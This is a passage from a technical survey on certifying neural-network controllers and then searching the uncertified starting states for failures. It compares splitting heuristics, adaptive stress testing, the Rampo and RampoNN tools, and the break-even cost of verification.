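The fraction compares the predicted margin with the width of the bounds. It is capped at 1 because the verifier will decide any cell whose margin exceeds that width, provided that the prediction is right and the bounds are no wider than the parent's. An undecided cell's interval contains both zero and the true robustness of every run, so it is at least as wide as the smallest margin in the cell.

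For example, a cell of volume 1 with a predicted margin of 0.05 and a parent width of 0.5 has a priority of 0.1. A cell with a quarter of that volume, a predicted margin of 0.6 and the same parent width has a priority of 0.25, so it goes first.

If the predicted robustness passes through zero inside a cell, the cell's priority is zero. The program seldom calls the verifier on such a cell anyway, because it also uses the Gaussian process to decide which calls to skip. Where $|\mu(s)| \le \sigma(s)$, the sign of the robustness is uncertain, and the program splits the cell without checking it. If a cell looks mixed but has already reached the minimum size, the program leaves it undecided.

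Using the Gaussian process does not affect soundness, because every verdict still comes from the bounds. A bad prediction can waste verifier time or leave a certifiable cell undecided, but it cannot remove a failure from the search.

### Which dimension to cut

Halving an $n$-dimensional cell along every dimension produces $2^n$ pieces, or 16 in four dimensions. Halving it along one dimension produces only two, but the best dimension to choose differs between mixed and loose cells.

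An invented system has two state variables, $a$ and $b$, both between 0 and 1. Its robustness is $a - 0.5$, so $b$ has no effect on the outcome. But the verifier's lower bound on the robustness is too low by 0.7 times the cell's width in $b$.

The computed bound is loose on the cell with $a$ in $[0.6, 1]$ and $b$ in $[0, 1]$. The smallest true robustness there is 0.1, but the bound is −0.6, an error of 0.7. Splitting the cell along $a$ never certifies any part of it, because even at $a = 1$ the bound is only $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$. Halving the range of $b$ three times reduces the error to 0.0875, which is less than 0.1, so all eight pieces are certified.

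The cell with $a$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$ is mixed. Cuts in $b$ don't help because every piece still contains both outcomes, so the cell needs a cut at $a = 0.5$. Even after that cut, a thin strip on each side of the boundary stays undecided, because the margin there approaches zero and any looseness in the bounds exceeds it.

Akinwande and colleagues use splits at later time steps in CLIPPER, which help when a cell's bounds are too loose. If a cell mixes safe and unsafe starting states, separating them requires splitting the starting states themselves.

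Geng and colleagues treat an undecided cell as mixed if the predicted robustness changes sign within it, and cut it along the dimension in which the prediction varies most. They treat every other undecided cell as loose. As in the invented system, the robustness is a poor guide to where to cut a loose cell, because it contains no information about the error in the bounds.

Instead they use an *action-divergence score*. For each dimension $d$, they imagine the cell cut in half, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the controller's commands:

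$$S_d(X) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\lVert u_t^{(1)} - u_t^{(2)} \right\rVert_1.$$

The method cuts a cell along the dimension with the highest score. If the two halves lead to very different commands, the verifier has to allow for a wide range of commands over the whole cell, and separating the halves should narrow that range. Computing the scores takes two short simulations per dimension, or eight for a four-dimensional cell.

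The sum over the whole run matters when the camera does not show every state variable. Two cars at the same distance and speed but with different brakes produce the same first image and receive the same first command. A few steps later, the car with the stronger brakes is slower and further from the obstacle, so the images and commands differ. The network verifier ReluVal's *smear* rule multiplies the gradient of the output by the cell's width in each dimension. Applied to the first command, *smear* gives the brakes a score of zero.

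The action-divergence score is only a proxy for how loose the bounds are, because it measures how much the commands differ between two runs. It also suits large cells better than the smallest ones, where the physics step causes much of the looseness.

### Eight methods with the same budget

Geng and colleagues compared eight methods on the four systems they had used to compare bounds, all with a horizon of 20 steps. MountainCar and Pendulum have two state variables. CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has four: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The braking system also has four: distance, speed, brake strength and a base deceleration. The last two stay constant during a run. In both CartPole and the braking system, the camera shows only two of the four variables.

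Each method had 400 seconds on a CPU for the two-dimensional systems and 800 seconds for the others. These limits included all simulations and model fitting. The smallest allowed cell was 1/256 of the initial set's width along each dimension for two-dimensional systems and 1/64 for four-dimensional ones.

The two uniform methods check cells from largest to smallest and halve every dimension. Five methods use the same Gaussian process for ordering and skipping and differ only in where they cut. The greedy simulation-guided method adapts Everett and colleagues' method to closed loops. It uses no Gaussian process and cuts the widest dimension. All methods except the first use LiRPA's linear bounds.

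Each entry gives the percentage of the initial set left undecided at the end of the budget. The number in brackets is the share decided, averaged over the whole budget, which is higher if a method makes progress early. A cell also counts as decided if the bounds prove that every run from it violates the property.

| Method | MountainCar | Pendulum | CartPole (4-D) | Braking (4-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
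| Uniform, interval bounds | 27.49 (0.711) | 100.00 (0.000) | 100.00 (0.000) | 89.11 (0.096) |
| Uniform, LiRPA | 0.94 (0.926) | 22.68 (0.395) | 27.46 (0.564) | 87.21 (0.086) |
| Gaussian process, all dimensions | 1.01 (0.928) | 20.44 (0.474) | 21.88 (0.606) | 80.55 (0.093) |
| Gaussian process, widest dimension | 1.01 (0.916) | 12.64 (0.490) | 17.94 (0.662) | 76.39 (0.110) |
| Gaussian process, dimension with most change in robustness | 1.01 (0.898) | 4.29 (0.662) | 63.36 (0.190) | 60.96 (0.238) |
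| Gaussian process, smear | 1.01 (0.768) | 7.85 (0.524) | 86.11 (0.033) | 83.25 (0.081) |
| Greedy simulation-guided | 0.94 (0.898) | 37.37 (0.329) | 33.29 (0.498) | 96.28 (0.023) |
| Action-guided | 1.01 (0.919) | 4.31 (0.662) | 8.18 (0.820) | 55.55 (0.319) |

On CartPole, action-guided splitting leaves 8.18% of the initial set undecided, compared with 17.94% when cutting only the widest dimension and 21.88% when halving every dimension. It is also the only method that decided 90% of the set within the time budget, reaching that point after 556 seconds. Halving every dimension is a weak baseline in four dimensions because each split creates 16 new cells. Comparing against cutting only the widest dimension gives a fairer estimate of what the action-divergence score adds, and the undecided share still falls by more than half.

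Cutting where the robustness changes most does very badly on CartPole, for the same reason as in the invented system. The cart's velocity has hardly any effect on whether the pole stays up, so this rule cuts velocity in only 6% of its splits, compared with 34% for the action-guided rule. But velocity changes where the cart appears in later images, which loosens the bounds. Smear never cuts velocity, because the current image doesn't show it.

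In two dimensions, it matters less which dimension is split. On Pendulum, cutting where the robustness changes most is as good as the action-guided rule. On MountainCar, halving every dimension is slightly better, reaching 90% after 63 seconds compared with 68. All the methods with LiRPA leave about 1% undecided there, and most of this probably lies on the boundary. At the minimum cell size, a steadily rising or falling boundary would cross up to 511 of 65,536 cells, or 0.8%, and those cells can't be certified whichever dimension is split.

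The braking results are much weaker. Even the best method leaves more than half of the initial set undecided. About 80% of uniformly sampled starting states satisfy the property, so at most about 20% of the initial set can fail, and at least 35% must be safe but undecided. The action-guided rule makes 53% of its splits on the two variables that the camera does not show, which suggests that the time budget is too small for four dimensions with bounds this loose.

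More cells do not make up for poor bounds, either. Interval bounds are fast to compute, so the uniform method made 132,689 calls with them on CartPole, nine times as many as with LiRPA, but it decided nothing. On the braking system, the two kinds of bounds gave similar results, but both left almost 90% undecided.

The LiRPA methods made about 12,000 to 17,000 calls in 800 seconds, or roughly 0.05 to 0.07 seconds per call. That is much less than the 0.8 to 1.9 seconds per box in the earlier timing comparison, perhaps because the program bounds many cells at once. A time budget should therefore be based on the time per call measured in the actual splitting loop.

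The action-guided rule's simulations took 70 seconds of the budget on CartPole and 112 seconds on the braking system. They also depend on a network that generates the camera images, and the certificates hold only when that network replaces the camera in the closed loop. Geng and colleagues compared the rules on four small systems and had to adapt the competing rules themselves, so the ranking might change on other systems.

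### When to stop splitting

Xiang and colleagues stop splitting at a minimum cell width, Clavière and colleagues stop after two rounds, and *BernBRS* stops when it has no pieces left or has used up a fixed budget. Everett and colleagues also list the improvement per step as a possible criterion. This is the closest of these to what a combined method needs, because splitting here is meant to save simulations.

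The rule is to stop when the next second of verifier time removes less than a second of search. Let $S$ be the time in seconds that it would take to search the whole initial set evenly by simulation, and let $r$ be the fraction of the initial set that the verifier currently decides per second. Each second of splitting then saves $rS$ seconds of search, and splitting is worthwhile while

$$r\,S > 1.$$

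The CartPole run shows how quickly $r$ can fall. Action-guided splitting decided the first 90% of the initial set in 556 seconds, or about 6 seconds per percentage point. In the remaining 244 seconds it decided only another 1.82 points, at about 134 seconds each. If an even search of the whole set would take an hour, each percentage point decided saves 36 seconds of simulation. The first 556 seconds of splitting, as a whole, clearly save more time than they take, but the last 244 would do so only if the full search took more than about 3.7 hours.

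The rate $r$ should come from recent progress, such as the last few hundred calls, because the average over the first 556 seconds hides the slowdown. The best time to stop might have been well before 90%.

Splitting reaches the limit sooner in higher dimensions. Halving a cell in all four dimensions leaves pieces one sixteenth as large, so a successful call on one piece removes one sixteenth as much search in about the same time, compared with a quarter as much in two dimensions.

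A cell's volume is the right measure of the simulations saved by certifying it only if the search would spread its simulations evenly. A falsifier that steers toward low robustness would run few simulations deep inside the safe region, so certifying cells there saves fewer than expected from their volume. Certifying cells near the boundary would save more, but those cells are the hardest to certify. An analyst who knows where the falsifier tends to search should replace each cell's volume with the share of simulations it would receive.

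The rule also assumes that the search has to cover all the remaining initial states. On the four-dimensional braking system, about one starting state in five violates the property, so the 1,000 simulations for the Gaussian process should include around 200 violations. An engineer who only wants to know whether the controller can fail would have the answer before the first verifier call.

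## Searching the cells that were not certified

When splitting stops, the uncertified region is a collection of boxes that may differ greatly in size. The simplest search draws starting states from it at random. A uniform draw takes two steps: pick cell $C_i$ with probability

$$\frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|},$$

where $|C_i|$ is its volume, then pick a point uniformly inside it. If some starting states are more common in operation than others, the probability that a real run starts in the cell replaces its volume. The search also draws a disturbance for every step of the run.

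Picking every cell equally often would send most runs to the tiny cells that adaptive splitting leaves along the boundary between safe and failing states. That may find a failure sooner, but the share of failing runs would no longer estimate the share of failing states.

Independent draws also miss some cells. On the grayscale braking benchmark, the proofs by Cai, Fan and Bak leave 7,331 uncertified cells of equal size. If an analyst draws 7,331 starting states at random from these cells, about 2,700 of them (37%) will get no run. Running one simulation in each cell takes the same number of simulations and covers every cell. Since the final report gives a verdict for each cell, it makes sense to give every cell at least one run and distribute the remaining runs by volume.

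### Giving an optimiser a domain with holes

Most falsifiers use the result of each run to choose the next one. They treat robustness as a function of the starting state and the disturbances, and search for its minimum. S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsifier, does this by stochastic optimisation. Such optimisers are normally designed to search a single box, but removing the certified cells leaves holes in it.

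One simple solution is to search each cell separately, since every cell is itself a box. However, the number of searches grows with the number of cells, and a search in one cell doesn't use results from neighbouring cells. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2024) used this method as a baseline in *Rampo*. They divided the starting states into boxes, ran S-TaLiRo in each, and found that the running time grew exponentially. With ten state variables, the most they tried, dividing each variable's range into two pieces requires 1,024 searches, and dividing it into three requires 59,049. Merging neighbouring cells into larger boxes helps where the uncertified region is compact.

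*Rejection* lets the optimiser propose points anywhere in the box and discards those in certified cells before simulating them. On a grid, checking whether a point is in a certified cell takes almost no time. If 98% of the box is certified, random sampling needs about 50 proposals for each simulation, which hardly matters when a simulation takes a second. Rejections matter more when the optimiser needs a lot of computation to choose each point, and a rejected point gives it no robustness value to learn from.

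With a *penalty*, every proposal gets a value, and proposals in certified cells get a large positive one. This can stop a local search from reaching a failure. Suppose the starting state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 10, the robustness is $8 - x$, and the verifier has certified the cell from 4 to 7. A local search that moves at most 1 at a time would find a failure from any starting point if it used the true robustness, because robustness falls as $x$ increases. With the penalty, a search that starts at 2 moves to 4 and stops. Four sevenths of the uncertified region lies to the left of the certified cell, so a search from a random uncertified state gets stuck more often than not.

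Rejecting points in certified cells has the same problem, because the search still cannot cross those cells. Simulations inside a certified cell never find a failure, but their results can help guide an optimiser. An analyst who excludes certified cells should therefore start at least one search in every connected piece of the uncertified region. Alternatively, the search can cross certified cells using predicted robustness, for example from the Gaussian process that guided the splitting. The prediction requires no simulation and, unlike a constant penalty, has a slope that the optimiser can follow.

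The exclusion can also go into the property, so that the falsifier looks for a run that violates "the run starts in a certified cell, or it stays safe". Tsujio and colleagues do something similar in Rampo, but they exclude ranges of control commands instead of starting states. To exclude a sequence of ranges, the formula has to require that the command is above or below its range in at least one step. The printed formula requires the command to be both above and below its range at every step, which is impossible, so anyone who reimplements it needs to correct this.

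### Which cells to search first

The verifier has already computed a lower bound on robustness for each undecided cell. These bounds can be an unreliable guide to which cells to search first, because a bound may be very negative only because it is loose.

Suppose that all cars starting in cell A stop with 2 to 4 m to spare, and the computed bounds on this margin are −4 m and 10 m. Cars starting in cell B have margins between −0.5 m and 0.5 m, with computed bounds of −1 m and 1 m. Ranking the cells by lower bound puts A first, although only B contains failures. One simulation from the centre of each cell would reveal the difference, with a margin of about 3 m in A and about zero in B.

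The lower bound also depends on the verifier, so a cell can move up the ranking because the analyst used a faster but looser verifier, even if the controller hasn't changed. Large cells have looser bounds, so the ranking partly reflects cell size.

A better ranking uses the lowest robustness found in simulation for each cell, or the Gaussian process's estimate for cells with few runs. A low upper bound on a cell's robustness is also useful, because no run in the cell can exceed it. Since no cell is dropped from the search, a poor ranking only delays finding a failure, as long as the budget eventually reaches every cell.

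### Searching over disturbances for the likeliest failure

Even a single starting state leads to a huge number of possible runs when the disturbance can change at every step, and many of the failures among them are not very informative. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment and causes a crash whatever the controller does. They therefore look for the most likely failure under a probability model of the disturbances.

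With $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability (or density) of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $A$ for the unsafe states as before, the problem is

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{\tau-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{\tau-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_\tau \in A,$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which the run fails. *Adaptive stress testing* treats this as a Markov decision process, a problem in which an agent chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a next state. Here the agent is the search algorithm, and its actions are the disturbances. The controller is part of the environment, and the search needs no knowledge of how it works. The reward is

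$$R(s, x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a constant and $d$ measures how far the run was from failing. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so among failing runs the one with the highest total reward is also the likeliest.

For this to work, every failure must score higher than every safe run. Suppose there are five possible winds with probabilities 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and a run has ten steps. The log-likelihood of a full sequence of winds then lies between −30.0 and −6.9. With $R_E = 0$ and a penalty of 30 for every run without a failure, the least likely failure scores higher than the most likely safe run.

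Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, penalise runs that end without a failure by a fixed amount plus an optional distance term. In their version of the pole-balancing system CartPole, the search applies an extra force to the cart at each step. A run that ends without a failure loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the normalised distance between its final state and the nearest failure. The distance term lets the search distinguish a near miss from a run that was never in danger.

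*Monte Carlo tree search* is one way to solve the problem. It builds a tree in which each node is a sequence of disturbances so far and each branch adds one more. A simulation goes down the tree, adds a new node when it leaves the part already built, and continues with random disturbances to the end of the run. The total reward then updates the average reward $Q$ of every branch on the way. At each node, the search picks the disturbance with the highest value of

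$$Q(s, x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s, x)}},$$

where $N(s)$ counts the visits to the node, $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search has tried this disturbance there, and $c$ controls how much the search explores.

For example, at a node with 100 visits and $c = 10$, a disturbance tried 4 times gets a bonus of 10.7, and one tried 50 times gets 3.0. The search therefore chooses the rarely tried one over the other unless its average reward is more than 7.7 points lower.

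If the disturbance is continuous, such as a force, the search could keep trying new values forever and never return to a promising one. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the number of values tried at a node to $kN^\alpha$ after $N$ visits. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a node visited 100 times has at most ten values. Reinforcement learning can replace the tree search, in which case a second neural network learns which disturbances to apply in each state.

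In both papers, the search starts from a given state. To cover an uncertified region, the solver can choose the starting state from the uncertified cells as the first move of each run, giving that choice its own probability if one is known. But neither solver is guaranteed to find the most likely failure within a finite budget, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local optimum.

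### Ending a run when it reaches a certified cell

Besides restricting where a run may start, the certificates can also end runs early. Once the system enters a certified cell, no later disturbance can make it fail, so the simulation can stop. Lee et al. and Koren et al. end a run only at a failure or at the time limit, so this cut-off would be an addition to their method.

Suppose the certificate for cell $C$ proves that every run from $C$ avoids $A$ for $T_C$ steps. A run with horizon $T$ enters $C$ at step $t$ without having failed. If the model does not change over time, the rest of this run is the same as a run that starts in $C$ at step 0 and lasts $T - t$ steps. It therefore cannot fail if

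$$T - t \le T_C.$$

A certificate for the full horizon always meets this condition. One for 20 steps can end a 50-step run only from step 30 onwards.

The argument needs three further conditions:

- **The certificate covers the disturbances in the search.** A proof for winds up to 5 m/s says nothing about a branch that may still contain a 10 m/s gust. A normal distribution has no upper limit at all, so no bounded range covers everything it can produce.
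- **The model and the unsafe set are the same at every step.** If an obstacle moves on a schedule, a position that is safe at step 0 may be unsafe at step 40. Adding time to the state and certifying cells in the larger state space fixes this.
- **The rest of the run depends only on the current state.** A limit on the total time spent close to another vehicle depends on the past, so a certificate computed with the clock at zero does not apply halfway through a run. A controller with memory causes the same problem, and in both cases the state has to include whatever the system remembers.

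Under these conditions the cut-off does not change the likeliest failure. Let $F$ be the set of disturbance sequences that lead to a failure from a given starting state, and $D$ the set of sequences that the rule drops. Every sequence in $D$ passes through a certified cell after which no failure is possible, so $D$ and $F$ have no member in common. Hence $F \setminus D = F$, and

$$\max_{x \in F \setminus D} P(x) = \max_{x \in F} P(x).$$

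The total probability of failure is unchanged for the same reason. The rule may still change which failure a search with a limited budget finds, because the search uses its runs elsewhere.

In pseudocode, with $R_E = 0$:

```
SEARCH(s0, T):
    best = none
    while simulations remain and the root is open:
        s = s0
        L = 0
        for t = 0, 1, ..., T:
            if s is unsafe:
                if L is higher than for best: best = this run
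                update the tree with L
                end this run
            if s lies in a certified cell C and T - t <= horizon(C):
                close this branch
                end this run
            if t = T:
                update the tree with L - penalty
                end this run
            x = choose a disturbance among the open branches
            L = L + log p(x | s)
            s = step(s, x)
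    return best
```

With a finite list of disturbances, a node closes when all its branches have closed. If the root closes, the search has proved that no sequence of disturbances from that starting state leads to a failure. With continuous disturbances, a node can't close this way because it always has untried branches.

In the braking benchmark, the rule can end a run early. A car starts 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Without braking it would roll about 79 m, so its safety depends on the controller. If the controller brakes fully from the start, after 26 steps the car is doing 9.7 m/s and is 20.4 m away, which puts it in the cell from 20.4 to 21.0 m and from 9.6 to 9.9 m/s. Even from the worst corner of that cell, a car that never brakes rolls only 19.6 m and stops short of the obstacle. The simulation can therefore end at this step, instead of continuing for another 25 steps under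 full braking or up to 77 if the controller releases the brake. This certificate holds for any variation in the camera images, because it does not depend on the network.

A tree search over disturbance sequences can skip everything below a node that lies in a certified cell. With 5 possible disturbances at each of 10 steps, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ sequences. At depth 3 there are $5^3 = 125$ nodes, each with $5^7 = 78{,}125$ continuations. If 25 of these nodes lie in certified cells, the search skips $25 \times 78{,}125 = 1{,}953{,}125$ sequences, or 20%. At depth 8, 25 certified nodes would remove only 625 sequences, because each node there has 25 continuations.

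Certified nodes that cover the same share of sequences can save different amounts of simulation time, because some winds are drawn more often than others. If the 25 certified nodes in the five-wind example above are the ones that begin with the middle wind, half of all runs with randomly drawn winds pass through them. Each of those runs stops after 3 of its 10 steps, which saves 35% of all simulation steps. If the 25 nodes are instead the ones that begin with the strongest gust from the left, only 5% of random runs pass through them and the saving is 3.5%. A tree search that has learned to sample strong gusts more often would change these savings, so an engineer should measure how often the rule applies in practice.

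The search also needs to know the state at every step, and some simulators do not expose it. Lee and colleagues tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system supplied as a compiled program with hidden internal state. Their search could only choose the seeds of the random number generator and observe the likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure had occurred. The cut-off does not work there because the search cannot check which cell the state is in.

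### What value to give a dropped branch

A dropped run has no final state, so any distance term in its reward can't be calculated. This doesn't matter if the reward has no such term. In Koren and colleagues' example of aircraft collision avoidance, every run without a failure receives the same penalty, so a dropped run can be given the penalty it would have received at the end.

When the reward includes a distance term, the fixed penalty is the obvious substitute, but it can mislead a tree search that averages rewards. Suppose four of a node's five branches enter certified cells and receive −10,000 each, while the fifth is a near miss that receives −30. The node's average is −8,006, so the search will prefer another node whose five branches all receive −100, even though the near miss is under the first node.

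A tree search therefore does better to close the branch and leave it out of the average, as in the pseudocode. The first node then has a value of −30, and the search returns to the near miss. The search doesn't overlook any failures by skipping the closed branch, because that branch contains none.

A reinforcement learner needs a score for every run it trains on, including runs that enter a certified cell. These runs could receive the usual penalty, based on the distance to failure at the point of entry. The penalty could instead use the smallest distance up to that point, which gives a higher score to a run that nearly failed before it recovered. The verifier's lower bound on the margin is less suitable because a loose bound makes a harmless branch look like a near miss. Whichever value the analyst chooses must stay below the score of the least likely failure, or the learner may steer runs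 into certified cells instead of toward real failures.

### Pruning branch sequences with Rampo and RampoNN

Rampo and its successor RampoNN narrow the search by removing branch sequences of a hand-written control program rather than cells. A program with three branches has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences over ten time steps.

Rampo first computes the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then uses the falsifier S-TaLiRo to search a sequence of ranges for commands that make the physical system fail. If S-TaLiRo finds any, Rampo narrows the ranges and searches again. Otherwise, it drops the whole group of sequences. Because a falsifier can miss failures, Rampo can drop a group that contains one. Tsujio and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the tool as incomplete.

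The Rampo paper tests its tool on a simple model of a drone that moves vertically and must stay below a certain height. Fifty runs of S-TaLiRo on the complete system found 9 failing branch sequences in 147 seconds. Rampo made 50 calls to its falsification routine and found 14 in 191 seconds, about 20% more per second. Rampo was also 3 to 98 times faster than the baseline that searches each box of starting states separately, for the same number of failures.

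RampoNN replaces the falsifier's verdict with bounds on robustness. It models the physical system with a network trained on simulation data and uses a second network to compute the robustness of a run. The second network needs no training, because robustness consists of nested minimums and maximums that can be built in directly. RampoNN drops groups of branch sequences that the bounds prove safe, as well as sequences that the computed states show to be unreachable. If the bounds for a group are inconclusive, it divides the group further. S-TaLiRo searches the complete sequences that remain uncertain. According to the abstract, RampoNN also ranks these sequences, but the published algorithm processes groups in the order they enter a queue and returns unordered sets.

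Both networks use *Bernstein polynomials* in place of ReLU neurons. A polynomial in Bernstein form lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, so its coefficients give bounds directly. However, minimum and maximum depend on the absolute value, which has a kink that a polynomial can only approximate. On the interval from −1 to 1, the degree-2 approximation of $|x|$ has coefficients 1, 0 and 1, which gives $(1 + x^2)/2$. This is 0.5 at $x = 0$ instead of 0. RampoNN has to widen the robustness interval by a bound on this error before it drops anything.

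A more serious concern is that the bounds may not hold for the physical system. They are rigorous for the trained network, and RampoNN enlarges the reachable set at each step to allow for the difference between the network and the system. But Tsujio and colleagues assume a bound on this difference and report no value for it. They report the networks' mean squared error, but that does not limit the largest error. If the assumed bound is too small, RampoNN can drop a branch sequence that fails in the simulator.

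Tsujio and colleagues compared the volume of the computed reachable set with the volume covered by about ten million random samples. For the engine model, the ratios were as follows:

| Network | ReLU | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 256 neurons | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 155 | 5.0 |
| 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | 18,701 | 20 |

The Bernstein bounds are less than twice as tight for the smallest network, and the large differences appear only with bigger networks. The paper describes the set for the largest Bernstein network as 19% larger than the sampled one, but the reported volumes show that it is 20 times as large.

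The main experiment used two systems. A water tank had to keep its level at or below 8 for 30 seconds, and a car engine had to keep either the speed below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. Both controllers have four branches, which makes about a million sequences over ten steps. Tsujio and colleagues increased the horizon from 2 to 10 steps, with a limit of three hours per run, and compared four methods:

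- **S-TaLiRo without pruning** ran out of time before it found failures that appear only after many steps.
- **RampoNN with ReLU networks** left almost every sequence uncertain, so it pruned almost nothing and also ran out of time.
- **Rampo** got through the whole tree but found fewer failures than RampoNN, perhaps because each of its many falsifier calls can miss one.
- **RampoNN with Bernstein networks** found the most failures, and was the only method to find the late failures of the engine at ten steps.

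According to the abstract, RampoNN accelerates the search "by up to 98.27%". If this means a reduction in running time, the search is up to about 58 times faster. The figure is hard to use for planning because the abstract doesn't specify the baseline or which of the two systems it refers to. The failure of the ReLU version is more informative because that version has the same tree, falsifier and order of steps, and differs only in the networks and the tightness of their bounds. Without tight bounds, certifying first adds work and removes almost nothing from the search.

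In a case study, a developer used RampoNN to repair the engine controller. RampoNN found a failure in the first version in 40 seconds. The second version added a rule for high speeds, and RampoNN found a new failure in the transition to that rule in 64 seconds. It found no failures in the third version after 17 minutes, though some sequences remained uncertain. But in the main experiment, which used the same program as the third version, RampoNN found failures at ten steps. Tsujio and colleagues do not explain the difference.

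Neither tool applies directly to a neural controller. A hand-written program with four branches gives four ranges of commands, but a ReLU network with hundreds of neurons can have an enormous number of combinations of active and inactive neurons, so it is more practical to divide the search into cells of starting states.

### Using risk estimates without removing anything

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, also analyse a controller before searching for failures, but they do not exclude any region. They build a small model of a reinforcement-learning controller's behaviour from recorded runs, instead of bounding the network.

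A clustering method called CAPS groups the recorded states into nodes and estimates how often the controller moves from one node to another. A separate network, the *risk critic*, estimates the future safety cost from each state, and nodes with a high estimate count as unsafe. The model checker Storm then computes whether the controller has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without visiting an unsafe node.

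If Storm finds no violation, the controller may still be unsafe, because the recorded runs may have missed the transition that leads to an accident. Le and colleagues therefore keep all states in the search and use the risk estimates only to choose where it starts. They run the controller from the riskiest states and check at each step whether the recorded data cover the situation well. To do this, they compare the outputs of five networks trained on the same data. If the outputs agree, the situation is probably familiar. The search then changes the state to reach less familiar situations.

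They tested the method on two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing, with 100 episodes for each search. One baseline, Storm, looked only for unfamiliar states. The other, DRLFuzz, looked for risky states without considering how well the data covered them. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. The guided search found 94 in the maze and 86 in the other navigation task, more than either baseline. DRLFuzz found the most violations on insulin dosing, 100, but their average distance from the recorded data was only 5.8, compared with more than 49 for the guided search.

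The guided search found more varied failures on insulin dosing, where the average distance between two violations was 71.5, compared with 35.0 for DRLFuzz. DRLFuzz found more varied failures in both navigation tasks, with average distances of 0.30 against 0.15 in the maze and 11.4 against 5.2 in the other task. DRLFuzz was also the fastest method overall.

In another experiment, Le and colleagues added a safety mechanism that switches to a more cautious controller when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task when it checked the model, but the guided search found 63 in the maze and 57 in the other task. The search should therefore include regions that pass such a model check, since excluding them would have missed all of these violations.

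A model built from samples can also be a poor copy of the controller. On insulin dosing, the action in the CAPS model matched the controller's action in only 37% of the nodes. With a simpler clustering method, the match rate fell to 25% and Storm found no violations. Le and colleagues bound the probability of missing a violation, but their theorem assumes that the model covers every unsafe run or flags the region where the run begins, and recorded runs cannot guarantee this.

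The published algorithm counts a violation whenever the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not an accident follows in the simulation. It also modifies the state mid-run, so the recorded states may not be reachable from any permitted starting state. Before reporting one of these violations as a failure, an engineer should reproduce it in a simulation that starts in the initial set and runs without such modifications.

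## What certification costs and how much search it saves

Excluding certified cells makes each remaining simulation more likely to find a failure. The time this saves depends on how rare failures are, how long a simulation takes, and how the search picks its runs.

### The break-even point for random search

Let $p$ be the share of the initial set that fails and $s$ the share that the verifier has certified. With disturbances, $p$ is the probability that a run with a random starting state and random disturbances fails. A random search of the whole initial set takes $1/p$ runs on average to find its first failure. Certified cells contain no failures, so a random run from the uncertified region fails with probability $p/(1-s)$, and the average falls to $(1-s)/p$. The saving is

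$$\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1-s}{p} = \frac{s}{p}.$$

Certification pays when it takes less time than $s/p$ simulations. If a simulation takes $t$ seconds and the verifier takes $C$ seconds, the condition is

$$C < \frac{s\,t}{p}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{s\,t}{C}.$$

Suppose one starting state in a million fails and the verifier has certified 90% of the initial set. The average search then falls from 1,000,000 runs to 100,000. The 900,000 runs saved would have taken 15 minutes at 1 ms each, or 104 days at 10 s each.

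In the comparison by Geng and colleagues, action-guided splitting took 556 seconds to decide 90% of CartPole's initial set. With 10-second simulations, a verifier that certified 90% in that time would save more search time than it used whenever fewer than 1.6% of starting states fail. With 1 ms simulations, it would do so only if fewer than about 1.6 in a million fail.

Certification saves only about one run on the braking benchmark because failures are so common. Even full braking cannot prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting states, so a random search takes an average of 3.1 runs to find a collision. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, certified 2,669 of the 10,000 cells. Excluding those cells lowers the average to 2.3 runs.

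Nobody knows $p$ before the search, and if the system has no failures, $1/p$ is infinite. In practice, an engineer stops after $N$ runs. Searching only the uncertified region at the same density takes $(1-s)N$ runs, so certification saves at most $sN$ runs. With a limit of 10,000 runs and 90% of the region certified, it saves at most 9,000 runs, which would take 9 seconds at 1 ms each or 25 hours at 10 s each.

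The same certificates can also be used in more than one search. An engineer can try a second falsifier, or a different probability model for the wind within the range that the proofs cover, without running the verifier again. The verifier's time then counts only once against the total search saved. Retraining the controller requires new certificates, because the old ones don't apply to the new network.

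### Estimating how often the system fails

Some engineers need the failure probability itself, and for this they have to keep simulating after the first failure. With $N$ random runs over the whole initial set, the share that fails estimates $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/N$. Let $w = 1-s$ be the probability that a run starts in the uncertified region. If all $N$ runs start there, each fails with probability $p/w$, and $w$ times the failing share estimates $p$. The variance of this estimate is

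$$w^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{p}{w}\left(1 - \frac{p}{w}\right) = \frac{p\,(w-p)}{N},$$

which is smaller than before by the factor

$$\frac{w-p}{1-p}.$$

The number of runs needed for a given accuracy shrinks by the same factor, which is almost exactly $w$ for rare failures. If $p$ is one in a million, estimating it with a standard error of 10% of $p$ takes about 100 million runs over the whole initial set, but only about 10 million if the verifier has certified 90% of the set. This saves 25 hours of computing at 1 ms per run and more than 28 years at 10 s per run.

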